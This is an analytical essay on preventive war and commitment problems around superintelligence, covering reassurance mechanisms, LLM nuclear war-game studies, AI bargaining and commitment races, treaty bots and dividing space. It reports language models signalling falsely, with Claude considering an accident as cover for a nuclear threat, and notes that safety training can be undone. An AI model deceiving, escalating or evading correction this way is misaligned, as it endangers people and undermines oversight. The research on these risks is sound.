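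Tied hands and reducible costs can work by making an attack unprofitable, even for an aggressive leader. If an aggressive leader would gain $100 by attacking and the attack would cost it $60, it would still come out $40 ahead and would break its promise. If the attack would cost $100 or more, it would have no reason to attack. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise, so the rival couldn't tell which it faced, but it could safely wait either way.

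Patell and Guest find one exception, in which the promise does distinguish the two kinds of leader. An aggressive leader might think that leaving its advantage unused would cost it $40, because its rival would eventually catch up and become dangerous. If breaking the promise cost more than $130, this leader would prefer a war now, costing $30, to making the promise. Its refusal would show the rival that it was aggressive, but the result would be a war.

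People may not judge signals as the model assumes. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely an imaginary country was to carry out a threat of war, varying the cost of the signal and which of four types it was. All four types made the threat more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when the cost was low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, found that both sunk costs and tied hands influenced how decision-makers from the Israeli parliament judged a country's resolve. These experiments concern willingness to fight, not restraint. But if governments judge promises similarly, an aggressive leader could reassure its rival with a sunk cost that proves nothing, which would prevent a war but leave the rival at the leader's mercy.

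States may rarely send pure sunk-cost signals. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) examines the examples scholars usually give and finds almost no clear-cut cases.

### Penalties that a stronger leader could ignore

A penalty that would restrain a government today might have little effect on it once it had superintelligence. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their country gains from it, and other states may no longer be able to impose a penalty.

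A deposit does not depend on anyone's disapproval, because the leader has already handed something over. But if a country's economy grew a hundredfold, a deposit worth 5 percent of its yearly output would be worth only 0.05 percent of that output. Patell and Guest speculatively suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made of things AI cannot make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts.

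The leader could also wait until its deposited money was returned and then attack. One answer is to keep many of the leader's AI chips in a country it does not control. The chips could stay there indefinitely because the leader could still use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked anyone. A strong enough leader might try to capture the chips while attacking its rival, but it would have to succeed at both.

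A more automatic arrangement would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, if sensors detected that it had struck first. A loose precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a rival that could fake the evidence of a strike could disarm the leader, so the leader would have to be surer that the evidence could not be faked if the penalty were heavier.

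### Leaders who change

The rival also has to consider what the leader will want later. New people may take office, and those already there may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. In the example, even a rival that is certain the leader is restrained today will attack if it sees more than a 30 percent chance that the leader will turn aggressive and crush it. A large enough penalty would restrain an aggressive successor too, but it would have to outweigh what the most aggressive possible successor would gain, and nobody can say in advance how much that would be.

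Patell and Guest suggest several partial remedies. The United States could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and regular diplomacy would give rivals fresh evidence about American intentions. Congress could also demand more say over the use of force, though the wording of any new law would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered a first strike with AI-designed weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end much sooner.

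These measures would take time to change a rival's mind. In his chapter for Perry World House and RAND, Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments can nearly always find some action or statement that confirms their suspicions. He adds that racing hard to win in AI may make reassurance harder, but that slowing down might not improve a country's image much.

### Removing the option to attack

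A foreclosure guarantee would make it impossible, or at least very difficult, for the leader to crush its rivals. Rivals who were sure it worked would not need to know the leader's intentions. The leader might build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing revolutionary weapons, or that had these abilities but always refused to use them for an attack.

No one can guarantee either at present. Dangerous abilities may appear as a by-product of making AI more capable in general, so the leader would have to suppress them deliberately. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would therefore need to check that the model was safe and that nobody had altered it since. It would also need to be sure the leader had no secret model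 elsewhere, which might mean tracking most of the country's large computers.

Even a reliable guarantee about AI systems might not be enough, because the systems could help with ordinary research that later led to new weapons. Forbidding such help would give up many of AI's benefits. A system that refused to take part in an attack might also help to build a successor that would. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that this would mean deliberately making AI systems hard to correct, when the ability to correct them is an important protection against accidents. Someone could also use the same technique to make worse principles permanent.

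The guarantee could apply to weapons instead. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields", weapons that could be used only for defence. A modern version might fire only after detecting an attack, or shut down on entering a rival's airspace. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these don't stop a government from using its own weapons.

Active shields would reassure no one unless they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal and rivals knew that the leader had no unrestricted weapons in reserve. Each side would also have reason to propose firing conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A limit based on location would be easier to agree on than a rule against striking first, because a missile can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war.

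### Why a rising side does not simply limit its power

Many of these difficulties arise because the leader keeps its advantage and promises not to use it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising side does not give up some of its future power instead. In his model, two states bargain over territory and also over the weapons and other resources that determine who would win a war. If they can divide these resources as they like, and the resources have no other use, they never go to war, however fast power would otherwise shift.

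In Powell's example of the $100 a year, A has an even chance of winning a war now and would be certain to win next year. B can get $800 by attacking, but A can credibly offer at most $480. Suppose A gives up enough weapons to hold its future chance of winning at 75 percent. From next year on, fighting would get it only $1,200 instead of $1,600, so it can credibly leave B $800 from later years. This is worth $760 today, and with this year's $100 the offer comes to $860. B accepts, and A also does much better than it would in a war.

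States do sometimes limit their power in this way. After the First World War, the American navy was on course to overtake Britain's, and relations between the two countries were tense. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, destroying some ships already in service and others under construction. The treaty had limited success, since Japan attacked the United States in 1941. In 1951 France and West Germany helped to found the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries essential to war under a common authority. The authority could fine members that broke the rules but could not physically force them to obey. Its monitoring would still give early warning if a member began to rearm. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than it appears, because states often avoid alarming their rivals without making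 an agreement that would be recorded. This is plausible, though hard to test.

Chadefaux identifies several conditions under which the solution can fail, and AI seems likely to meet most of them. Some capabilities come only in large steps. A state may be too weak without its first nuclear weapon and too threatening with it, and the same could be true of superintelligence. Some sources of power are also valuable in themselves. A state would give up a battleship more readily than a system that also cured diseases and ran its economy. In such cases, war becomes possible in Chadefaux's model if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side won't make large sacrifices now for later gains.

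Third parties can also be an obstacle to restraint. If the United States held back its AI to reassure China, it would be weaker against everyone else too. Domestic politics is another obstacle. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister signed another naval agreement, which many in the army and on the political right regarded as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him the same year.

Knowledge is another difficult case, because a country can't discard its knowledge of how to train a model the way it can scrap a ship. Chadefaux argues that intangible strengths are useful mainly in combination with material ones, so a state can still limit its power by giving up the material part. For AI, this would mean limiting chips and data centres. That might work for some time, but better algorithms would gradually let the leader do more with the chips it kept.

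### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest's strongest argument is that rivals won't be certain they are about to be crushed. They may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, as Fearon does, or that the United States will get it, or that it would want to crush them. Suppose a rival sees an 80 percent chance that AI can give someone a decisive advantage, an 80 percent chance that the United States would then be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that it would then want to crush the rival. The overall chance is 32 percent, just above the 30 percent at which the rival would attack in the earlier example. If American promises lowered only the last figure, to 40 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 26 percent and the rival would wait.

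Imperfect penalties become useful for the same reason. Suppose the leader has a 50 percent chance of being restrained, a 25 percent chance of being mildly aggressive and a 25 percent chance of being extremely aggressive. If the mildly aggressive kind would gain $50 from an attack and the extremely aggressive kind $100, a $60 penalty would deter only the mildly aggressive kind. That would still halve the chance of an attack, from 50 to 25 percent, so the rival would again wait.

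A promise may not have to last forever. If the rival expects to catch up in ten years, it only needs to feel safe until then. A deposit that the leader could not recover for several years after reaching superintelligence would give the two sides time to negotiate and the rival time to develop its own AI.

By the same arithmetic, sabotage would be harder to prevent than war. If covert sabotage cost the rival only $10 and worked as well as a war, it would be justified once the rival's chance of being crushed exceeded 10 percent. A rival that put each of the three chances at 50 percent would put its chance of being crushed at 12.5 percent. It would hold back from war even without promises, but the leader would have to reassure it further to prevent sabotage.

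Patell and Guest accept that today's measures would probably not completely reassure a rival that is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that it wants to use that advantage against them. The promise they consider also covers only a rival's survival. A state that expected to survive but lose its allies or a disputed territory would still have the motive for preventive war that Powell describes.

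Attempts at reassurance can also alarm rivals. New rules for secret weapons programmes might lead them to think that the United States was about to have new weapons. If the leader had a reliable way of making commitments, rivals could threaten war unless it promised much more than to leave them alone. And a leader that made itself easier to punish would be more exposed to attack. Mueller says a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures others.

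Patell and Guest write mainly about promises by the American government, although American companies are developing the most advanced systems. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A government's promise might therefore reassure nobody unless it also bound the country's AI companies. If a company became strong enough to ignore its government, it would have to make its own credible promise, without a legislature or treaties to back it up.

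## AI systems that advise and bargain for their rulers

A ruler unsure whether to believe a rival's promise could ask an AI system for advice, and might eventually let the system negotiate for him. The system might estimate the odds of a war better than he can, and bind itself to a deal in ways that no human can. These abilities could help rulers avoid wars that arise from private information or commitment problems, but could also help them bluff and make threats. For now, most evidence about AI in this role comes from language models playing games.

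### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a much larger army.

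In two of the seven scenarios, one state was rising and the other declining, as in Powell's model. The other five were a test of a state's commitment to its allies, a contest over rare minerals, a standoff over disputed territory, a plot to overthrow the government, and a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike. Four of the seven had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose an action and a public signal of what it would do, which did not have to match the action. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score to measure escalation, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. All-out conventional war scored 100, a nuclear strike on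 a military target 450, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. When a model chose a nuclear option, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that an accident would replace it with a more extreme one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level of a nuclear strike on a military target. (This may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because threats against cities score higher than such a strike and so count toward the figure.) In 76 percent, at least one side went as far as threatening the other's cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 made a less extreme choice that an accident escalated to all-out war.

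Eight of the 30 options involved giving ground, the smallest being a symbolic gesture, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's low-level moves matched 84 percent of the time, but 70 percent of its moves in the middle of the scale went further than it had signalled. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust while little was at stake and exploiting it later. But his measure makes small moves look more honest than large ones, because it counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal. The conventional options all lie between 3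 and 100, while neighbouring nuclear options can be 150 points apart. A model that signalled military exercises (40) and then launched a full-scale assault (80) would be counted as matching its signal.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when there was a deadline. It lost every open-ended game it played against another model, but won six of its eight games with deadlines. The highest level it reached in a typical game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since no scenario was played both with and without a deadline. The result is still worrying for preventive war, because a rival about to gain superintelligence creates a deadline. A system that had seemed cautious in ordinary tests might give very different advice as that deadline approached.

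### What the game rewarded

The game's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but deaths and ruined cities did not count against the winner. Fearon's bargaining range exists because war destroys things that both sides value, and the game's scoring left out most of that destruction.

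The models also had little chance to bargain. Each saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so neither could respond to a warning before the other carried it out. A threat could also win the game without persuading the opponent. In one standoff, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, without Claude deciding to give in.

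The briefings pushed in the same direction. In the nuclear-strike scenario, they told each model that the side that hesitated would face annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In the two power-transition scenarios, they told the declining state that backing down would set off challenges around the world. Payne reports that in every power-transition game the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted, and counts this as support for theories of preventive war. But Claude, playing the rising state, justified a bold move by citing the scenario's statement that the opportunity "may not come again". The games therefore tell us little about whether a model would think of preventive war unprompted. They do suggest that models will act on a briefing that makes defeat sound intolerable, and a frightened ruler might well write one.

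Payne also notes that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence. Newer models have since replaced all three. Because no human leaders played the same game, the results can't show that the models were more warlike than people would have been. Payne cites an earlier study, however, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

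Two of the same models looked much more peaceful in another test. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios, each based on a standard game from game theory. In Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but the worst outcome comes if neither does. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each chose what was best for the two sides together in 91 percent of the Chicken scenarios. They did worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of these scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash in 18 percent. In one of them, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

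These scenarios described the harm from mutual conflict plainly, and each required a single decision. Payne's models made many decisions in a contest that rewarded escalation. So none of these models should be called peaceful or warlike in general, and a ruler could get either kind of advice depending on how he described the problem. Cobben and colleagues also found that changing the game could improve outcomes by up to 31 percent, and that adding a mediator helped most.

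### A race to commit

The models in these experiments could make threats and promises but could not prove that they would keep them. More capable systems might be able to. In June 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI, published DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a general account of how such systems might bargain. DiGiovanni describes two AI agents that each eventually settle on a program, meaning a procedure that determines what the agent will demand and what it will do if they fail to agree. Each program can take the other into account.

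Until each agent knows which program the other has committed to, it can take three kinds of action. It can bind itself, wholly or partly, in a way the other can verify. It can open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has committed to. Or it can prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to make commitments. Once both agents know, the programs bargain. If their demands are compatible, they divide whatever is in dispute. If not, each does what it was committed to do, which may mean fighting.

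The danger is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose two AI agents are dividing $100 for their rulers, and a war would be worth $30 to each side. Each agent can either stay flexible or commit irrevocably to demanding $65. The payoffs are as follows:

| | B stays flexible | B commits to $65 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | A gets $50, B gets $50 | A gets $35, B gets $65 |
| **A commits to $65** | A gets $65, B gets $35 | A gets $30, B gets $30 |

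If A commits to demanding $65 of the $100 and B finds out in time, B should give in, because the remaining $35 is better than the $30 it could expect from a war. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. But B may make the same commitment before it learns of A's. Together they have then demanded $130 out of $100, so they fight. Both would now prefer an even split, but their commitments prevent them from accepting one.

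Suppose the two sides choose at the same moment, and nothing indicates which of them should give way. In the only equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each commits with 75 percent probability, because when the other side commits at that rate, committing and staying flexible have the same average payoff. Both commit about 56 percent of the time, which leads to war. Each side's average payoff is $38.75, compared with $50 if both had stayed flexible.

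A more destructive war doesn't necessarily make the two sides more careful. If a war were worth only $10 to each side, a flexible agent would accept $15, so its rival could commit to demanding $85. Each would then commit 87.5 percent of the time, and the chance of war would rise to about 77 percent. (If the demand stayed at $65, the chance of war would fall to 14 percent.) In the earlier example, where each side might have a secret AI system, a sufficiently destructive war removed the problem because even the stronger side would accept half. Here, the destructiveness of war makes extortion profitable, so nuclear-armed factions can't rely on the horror of war to protect them from this kind of failure.

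The game also has equilibria in which one agent commits, the other gives way, and there is no war. These require both agents to expect the same one to give way. DiGiovanni does not assume that AI agents will reach an equilibrium, and each may be wrong about what the other has done.

### Commitments with conditions

Besides making a rigid demand or giving in, each agent could run a program that accepts half and fights anyone who insists on more. Two such programs would split the $100 evenly. If A learned that B was running one, A would lose by insisting on $65, because B would fight and A would end up with $30 instead of $50.

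This works only if the two agents agree on what counts as a fair share. One ruler might think shares should depend on military strength, and the other that they should depend on population. Each might then sincerely insist on $55, and they would fight over the $10 by which their claims overlap. A less rigid program would refuse an excessive demand only some of the time. If B thinks an even split is fair and A demands $55, B could accept 75 percent of the time. A would then get $48.75 on average, which is less than the $50 it would get by asking for half. An honest disagreement would lead to war one time in four instead of every time.

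A program can also protect its owner and exploit others. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other agent would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. An agent that would provably give in gets nothing against such an opponent, so each agent has reason to make itself provably stubborn, which is how incompatible demands arise.

An agent that has a good program in mind but can't yet bind itself to it might also refuse to listen to its rival. The rival would have reason to rush to commit to a high demand first only if it expected the agent to hear the demand and give in, so the agent can make such a demand pointless by closing its communication channels. The rival could do the same, as DiGiovanni points out, and both would then be choosing blindly, as in the table.

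Some early commitments might make bargaining by AI systems less dangerous. A developer could include a strong norm of impartial bargaining in its AI's published rules of behaviour, so that outsiders could check it. The developer could also give the AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that the AI cares about, so that an opponent would threaten that instead of what the AI's owner values.

The account assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. It covers only two agents, so a reputation for toughness or fairness has no effect on later dealings with others. DiGiovanni expects real cases to involve both false promises and secrets, but does not expect them to change which remedies look most promising. That may be true, but they could still change the risk of war. Secrets can cause wars even if nobody races to commit, and doubtful commitments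 may give less reason to race. The account shows how capable systems could end up fighting, but does not estimate how likely that is.

### Proving strength without giving it away

AI might also remove some of the causes of war. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had realised that it would not stay limited. AI assistants might help leaders foresee such consequences and handle complicated negotiations, and might make hot tempers less dangerous.

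Better technology could also help with private information. The United States may find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike without revealing something that would help an attacker destroy them. Assadi thinks that such problems could conceivably be solved by zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything more. A leader's resolve is harder to prove, but a reliable lie detector, which does not yet exist, would let him show that he was willing to fight.

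In the earlier example of secret AI systems, a war would cost each side $15, and no mediator could reduce the chance of war below 20 percent. That risk would disappear if a side that had such a system could prove that it had one. It would want to do so to get a better deal, and its rival would take silence as a sign of weakness. The two sides would then know each other's strength and could divide the $100 accordingly.

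But this assumes that the proof doesn't weaken the system. Suppose only A has such a system, and it gives A a 90 percent chance of winning a surprise attack, which makes attacking worth $75 to A. If B knew about the system, it could take precautions that cut A's chance to 55 percent. War would then be worth $30 to B, so B would concede at most $70 to avoid it. A therefore gains more by keeping the system secret and attacking. A zero-knowledge proof would hide how the system worked, but B might only need to know that it existed. For example, B could disconnect a vulnerable network without learning where the weakness was.

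Assadi expects people to invest in ways of proving their honesty, because being trusted is valuable. But he thinks it is unclear whether technology will help transparency or deception more. His uncertainty seems right, especially because the same AI system could help one ruler verify a claim and another fake the evidence for it.

### When neither side knows how strong it is

A proof is useful only if there is something definite to prove, and Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI capabilities are unusually difficult to measure. He writes about war between AI systems and humans, but much of this argument applies equally to human rulers armed with AI. Nobody can work out the chance of winning a war from a score on a multiple-choice test. Armies have used most conventional weapons many times, but there is little record of how advanced AI performs in battle. AI systems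 may also behave unexpectedly in conditions their developers didn't test, and nobody can reliably predict what they will do by examining their internals.

This uncertainty is dangerous mainly when it leads two rulers to estimate the odds differently. Goldstein thinks bluffing could have a larger effect when so little is known, because a ruler who can't measure his rival's AI has no good way to dismiss an exaggerated claim about it. Each ruler might also trust his own system's forecast, and the two systems might analyse the evidence in different ways.

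Goldstein recommends better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include them. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse data much as humans do. Rival factions could similarly use systems that reason alike, which is close to what Kreps hopes for. This would help, but each ruler would still give his own system secret information, and two similar systems might make the same mistake. In Payne's games, between 6 and 11 percent of each model's forecasts were too low by at least 200 points, which is the gap between a nuclear test meant as a warning and a nuclear strike on a military target.

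Goldstein also worries that fast AI decisions could force people to respond just as fast, which would lead to more mistakes. Accidents would then be especially dangerous. They happened in 86 percent of Payne's games, and the side responsible could have said publicly that they were accidents. Some models instead reasoned about how to exploit the confusion. Claude, for instance, considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An incident channel like the one the United States and China have announced would be of little use if each side's AI advised it to stay silent.

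Limits on fighting could also fail. Goldstein, following Schelling, explains that such limits survive because each side expects the other to respect them. Everybody recognises the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Payne's models also distinguished between the two, but they often crossed that line and treated all-out nuclear war as the line that mattered. If a ruler followed such advice while his opponent still regarded any nuclear use as the start of all-out war, a strike that the ruler meant to be limited could bring an all-out nuclear attack in reply.

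### Machines that enforce a deal, or a threat

Rivals could solve the commitment problem by building a machine that enforces their agreement. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", robots that two rivals would design together to enforce a treaty without further orders from either. Treaty bots would be a stronger commitment than the deposits a leader might use to back its promises, because neither side would have to decide whether to impose a penalty.

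The rivals would have to trust a machine that each had helped to build, and Assadi gives an example of how this could go wrong. The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, was based in 2015 on a scenario in which two countries dismantle nuclear weapons under inspection. Software would compare each object with a real warhead and report only whether it was similar enough. Contestants had to write a program that looked correct to expert readers but secretly let fakes through. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A stricter programming language might have blocked this trick, but the two sides could still misinterpret what they had agreed to build.

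Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems could avoid this problem just by showing each other their code, as some people expect, if the systems resemble today's neural networks. Such a network's behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that nobody knows how to read, so an AI system might understand its own workings no better than a person understands their brain. He allows that future systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent because this would help them cooperate.

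If the technology did work, it could enforce an ultimatum as easily as a treaty. A ruler could build a machine that he could not call off and that would attack unless his rival handed over a province. His threat would then be as believable as any promise. If both rulers did this, or if the rival refused, the machines might attack even though neither ruler still wanted them to. A method that worked only for promises would be much safer, but it would be hard to design, because a promise to leave a rival alone if he complies is also a threat to attack him if he doesn't.

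Most rulers will probably want to be able to overrule their own AI systems, which limits both the danger and the benefit. If a ruler can switch off his AI or change its instructions, a rival has no more reason to believe the AI's commitments than the ruler's own. To make a commitment fully credible, he would have to give up that control, and then he could not correct the system if it had misunderstood the situation. He might accept this for something limited, such as a payment the system would make to his rival if he attacked. He would be far more reluctant to give up control of his army, so an AI's promise not to attack would mean little while he could still order the attack himself.

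## Dividing space: how much of the future could a war destroy?

How much future value a war destroys depends more on what the survivors can still do, and on which of them gets to decide, than on how many people it kills.

### What different wars would leave behind

Even if civilisation took a thousand years to recover from a war, the delay would be a tiny part of a future that might last for millions of years. But the rebuilt civilisation could have quite different values, which could make the future worse or better than it would have been without the war. Forethought suggests that today's moral views may owe a lot to chance, and that they might be much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War.

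A war that leaves one victor in control might destroy hardly any resources. The loss then depends on how the victor's plans compare with what the rivals would have done in peace. If peace would have achieved 8 percent of the value of the best possible future and the victor achieves 5 percent, the war has destroyed three-eighths of that value. If the victor achieves 10 percent, the war has improved the long-run future, even if it killed many people. Forethought was surprised by how many readers of its drafts thought even a dictator would have a good chance of working out what is best and doing it. If those readers are right, one side's victory would do little damage to the long-run future, but Forethought thinks this kind of moral convergence is unlikely.

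Human extinction would destroy everything peace would have brought, which in the same example is 8 percent of the best possible future. The loss would be smaller if another species or the AI systems left behind went on to create something of value.

A war could also do lasting damage to some of the resources in space while leaving people alive to use the rest. If value grows in proportion to resources, ruining half of the galaxies within reach halves the value anyone can achieve, but if a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way is nearly all that matters, ruining distant galaxies destroys almost no value.

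Nuclear war is the case people have studied most. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine, as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and crops failed. A few billion people would still survive. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's potential within the next century at about one in a thousand. That figure takes into account the likelihood that no such war happens. If the chance of a full-scale war were 5 percent, Ord's estimate would imply that such a war had about a 2 percent chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

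Both numbers are rough, and Ord's is a personal judgment. If he is roughly right, an ordinary nuclear war would usually not be ruinous, and the threat of nuclear retaliation looks much better than in the earlier example, where a nuclear war destroyed 60 percent of future value. But neither estimate covers a war between factions with superintelligence, who might have much larger arsenals and engineered diseases.

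### Who wants which part of space

The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the sun's light, and the sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way. Billions of other galaxies may be within reach of ships that travel close to the speed of light. Superintelligence might soon be able to design ships that build copies of themselves from material they find. If so, a few early launches could determine who owns most of the reachable universe.

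Some rulers could easily divide space among themselves. In one of Forethought's examples, one group takes the Milky Way, another takes every other accessible galaxy, and each gets nearly everything it wanted.

Suppose A puts 90 percent of its value on the Milky Way and 10 percent on everything else, while B has the opposite priorities. If A takes the Milky Way and B takes the rest, each gets 90 percent of what it wants. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the winner would also end up with 90 percent, so neither side would gain by attacking even if it were certain to win. Now suppose both care about all resources equally and a war would still destroy a tenth of them. An even split gives each side 50 percent, so a side would expect to gain by attacking if it thought its chance of winning was above about 56 percent.

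Rulers whose values look similar may have less to trade with each other. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but serve different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. The worshippers want the same resources for incompatible purposes, so each could probably make a better deal with the environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

Rulers may also want more as they get richer. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill suggests that people might come to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. He points out that billionaires give away only a slightly larger share of their wealth than the middle class does. A ruler who would be content with one galaxy today might want a thousand once he had it. This is a reason to agree on a division early, while many people would still settle for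 a small share.

### A race that wastes the prize

Even without a war, two factions might waste much of space by hurrying to claim it. Suppose each can expand slowly and waste nothing, or expand fast and burn 30 percent of its share as fuel. If both choose the same speed, they claim equal shares. If only one goes fast, it claims 90 percent.

| | B expands slowly | B expands fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A expands slowly** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 63 |
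| **A expands fast** | A gets 63, B gets 10 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Each side does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and together use up 30 percent of the prize. This race is not a war, but it could destroy more of the future than most wars would.

Both sides would prefer a treaty that set the borders and the speed in advance. It would be hard to enforce, because news of a breach travels no faster than light, and nobody may be able to catch ships that already travel at nearly that speed. A government that expected its rival to launch first might attack while the ships were still under construction. If letting the rival go first would cut the government's chance of winning a later contest from 50 to 10 percent, then under Powell's formula for patient sides it would attack whenever a war would destroy less than about 29 percent of the prize.

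A treaty also has nothing to offer "locusts", Forethought's word for actors that value expanding through space as fast as possible for its own sake. An ordinary ruler burns a star only to get ahead of his rivals, so he will stop if they do, but a locust would carry on regardless. Its neighbours would have to match its speed, defend themselves or stop it early.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that if factions race to launch probes, those who want to think carefully about what to do with the universe will fall behind those who don't. A race would also make it harder to put protections in place everywhere before the settlers disperse. He thinks that, without serious countermeasures, it could destroy about as much value as locusts could.

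### Whether distance protects the defender

How much settlers need to fear their neighbours depends on whether it is easier to attack or defend a star. Distance seems to favour defence. A faction that reaches a star first can use a small part of the star's resources to protect it, while an attacker has to carry its weapons across several light years and would probably need to send far more than the defender used. If that is right, the first settlers can keep what they claim. Rulers would have little to gain from a surprise attack on another star, and the fear of surprise attack, which drives preemptive war, would mostly disappear.

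But the most efficient way to use a star might be to surround it with enormous, flimsy structures that can't dodge a projectile. A settler would then have to choose between using the star efficiently and being able to defend it. An attack at nearly the speed of light would also give almost no warning.

Greenblatt puts the chance that defence has the advantage in most respects at perhaps 80 percent. He concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value in expectation. This assumes that the future would be worthless if attack has the advantage and undamaged if defence does. Neither assumption seems quite right. If locusts destroyed half the value in the first case, and guarding against them used up 5 percent in the second, the expected loss would be 14 percent.

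Greenblatt's estimate also concerns actors who can't be talked out of expanding. Ordinary rulers who want to use what they claim have reason to make deals even if attack is easy, so the loss from conflict among them could be smaller.

If defence has the advantage between the stars, the years just before the factions settle other star systems could be more dangerous, since they would be the last chance to resolve disputes by force. While all the factions live on or near Earth, an attack might take minutes to arrive, and each may know that whoever leaves first will be safe. Agreeing how to divide space before anyone leaves would remove much of the pressure to fight, provided the factions trusted the agreement.

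### Fighting once or arming for ever

Over a very long standoff, rivals who never attack each other might spend more on defences than a war would cost. Powell showed that they may then fight to end the expense, even if the balance of power is not shifting.

Suppose A and B each hold half of all resources, are equally likely to win a war, and together spend a fraction m of the total on deterring each other. In peace, each has (1 − m)/2 left. A war destroys a fraction d of the total, and the winner takes the rest and has nobody left to deter, so each side gets (1 − d)/2 on average. Both therefore do better by fighting whenever m is greater than d.

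Whether the damage from a war is temporary matters a lot to factions that expect to last a very long time. Suppose a war would cost a century's output, after which civilisation would recover completely, while an armed peace would cost 1 percent of output every year. Over a thousand years, the armed peace would cost ten years' output, a tenth as much as the war. Over 10,000 years, the two would cost the same, and over a million years, the armed peace would cost a hundred times as much as the war.

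Patience usually helps people cooperate, but here it makes war more attractive. A ruler who values a dollar next year at 95 cents today, as in the earlier examples, would not give up the next century to avoid a 1 percent expense, because that century holds more than 99 percent of what he cares about. A ruler who expected to live indefinitely and cared about every century equally might think the war worthwhile.

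A war that permanently ruined 5 percent of the reachable galaxies would never be worth fighting to save 1 percent a year, however long the standoff would otherwise last. The rulers most tempted by the argument for war would be those who expected a quick war and a full recovery, and they could easily be wrong about both.

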